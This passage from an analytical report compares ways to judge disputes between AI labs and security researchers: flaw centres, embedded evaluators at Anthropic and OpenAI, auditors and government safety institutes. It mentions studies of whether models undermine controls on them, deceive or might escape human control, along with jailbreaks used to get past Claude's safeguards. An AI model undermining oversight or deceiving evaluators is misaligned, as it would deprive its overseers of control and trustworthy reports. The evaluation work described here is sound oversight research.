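But the centre would coordinate reports, not judge them. If one lab called the hijacking a flaw and another called it expected behaviour, the centre could compare their answers but couldn't make either lab change its answer. The comparison would still be useful. FireTail embarrassed Google in much the same way, by showing that three competing products blocked FireTail's hidden-text attack.

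Companies and researchers have built pieces of this system since 2025. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research supplies some of the rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other. Outsiders can't file reports under that agreement. The bill in Congress for a national database of AI flaws would be closer to the proposed centre.

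Bugcrowd and HackerOne have a commercial interest in the idea. In its account, Bugcrowd recommends that labs pay for more kinds of flaws and suggests that platforms like its own handle the reports. If the two companies also ran the shared centre, the centre's independence would depend on who paid them.

### Evaluators with inside access

In September 2026, two months after news of the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies have since started to carry out their promises, on quite different terms.

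| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with eleven weeks for the first assessment | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and part of its risk report | Its own conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
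| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

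A dash means the table has no detail. The entries for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see confidential evidence and report their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require METR to remove non-public information.

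*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under the arrangement, discloses that Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

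METR also contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had agreed to terms that allowed this, which suggests that it didn't want only flattering reviews. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

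Deeper access may make this problem worse. In early 2026 METR ran a smaller pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which it saw their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except for items the report points out. An evaluator who sees more secrets will usually have to leave more out of the report, so a heavily redacted report can rest on better evidence than an unredacted one.

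The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be one. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. METR disclosed the social ties itself. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

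The staffing complaint has some force. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. Its public disagreement with Anthropic also counts against the idea that friendship has silenced it. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. METR can only publish, while a bank supervisor can impose penalties and can't be sent away when the bank dislikes its findings.

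Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models, so even if it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

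#### Four assessors at OpenAI

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI began by publishing four areas for its assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publishing their findings. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

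The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. This is a serious gap, because bounties don't cover internal models either.

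Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but the public may still never learn of a problem that an employee reveals if it leaves no written trace.

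Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

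The assessors also differ in how independent they are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the idea, which suggests it values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer.

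OpenAI's terms with Transluce include an appeal process that could be useful in other disputes. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the full, unredacted report. The committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, but it is further from the staff who made the decision than anything the public bounties offer.

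#### Could they review bounty decisions?

The assessments described so far cover models and internal safeguards, so the researcher with the suspended account couldn't take her case to any of these evaluators. But an evaluator inside a lab could check a random sample of the lab's decisions. If it reread 200 rejected reports and found ten wrongly rejected, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%. The lab could publish that figure without revealing any jailbreaks. The evaluator would also have the server logs, which an outside mediator lacks.

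### Accredited auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to financial auditing. Independent experts would get secure access to a lab's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and publish a summary or redacted report. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version.

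The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and a fuller view of risks across the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

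An auditor could check whether a lab kept its promises to researchers in general, but wouldn't normally rule on one researcher's complaint. Checking whether Anthropic met its deadline for acknowledging reports would be easy. Checking whether the company judged good faith fairly would be harder, though the auditor could read the files and look for inconsistent decisions.

Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. In most financial audits the company being audited pays, which gives auditors a reason to please it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors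 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several of the same protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop labs from seeking out a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, like the board Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise accounting firms. This overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the overseer's standards. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that might become auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in creating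 a market for AI audits.

Some mechanisms for ordering audits already exist, including the Illinois law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that labs don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify or refute. An audit would then mostly record the auditor's opinion, so she would rather have companies show their evidence. This is a strong objection to auditing claims about loss of control, but a much weaker one to auditing how a lab treats researchers,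 because dates, payments and reasons for rejection are ordinary records.

### Government institutes

The United States and Britain set up AI safety institutes after the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute. Governments appoint and pay their staff, so the institutes are financially independent of the labs. But they still rely on the labs for access to models, because testing before release is voluntary in both countries.

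In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They separately tested its biological, hacking and software-development abilities and its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. The public got a detailed account from someone other than the company, but only after the model was on sale.

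An institute could also judge disputed jailbreaks. The researcher would submit the jailbreak in confidence, and government scientists would run it many times and report how often it worked and how dangerous the outputs were. Staff with security clearances could examine a biological jailbreak that a bounty platform shouldn't handle. Neither institute currently offers researchers this kind of appeal, and a lab wouldn't have to accept the findings.

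The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows why such a judge is needed and why one is hard to find. An institute could have repeated the tests and published the results, which might have carried more weight than the opinion of an expert Anthropic had chosen. But the US government had restricted the model, so Anthropic might have had equally good reason to distrust an American institute. The British institute could have given a second opinion.

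### How the alternatives compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements and assume the two proposals would work as intended. "Appeal" means a chance to challenge the judge's own decision, and "public record" means outsiders can read the decision and the reasons for it.

| Judge | Independence | Power to bind | Expertise | Speed | Appeal | Public record | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
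| Bounty platform | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | The lab is its customer |
| Coordination centre | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | High | It can publish a flaw but can't make a lab fix it or restore an account |
| Regulator, as under Article 40 | High | High | Medium | Low | High, through the courts | Medium | It is slow and excludes freelancers |
| Shared flaw centre (proposed) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | High | It would pass on reports without settling disputes |
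| Embedded evaluators | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium | The lab controls their access and can end it |
| Accredited auditors (proposed) | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium | They have no settled methods for the largest risks |
| Government institutes | High | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Labs take part voluntarily, and governments have interests of their own |
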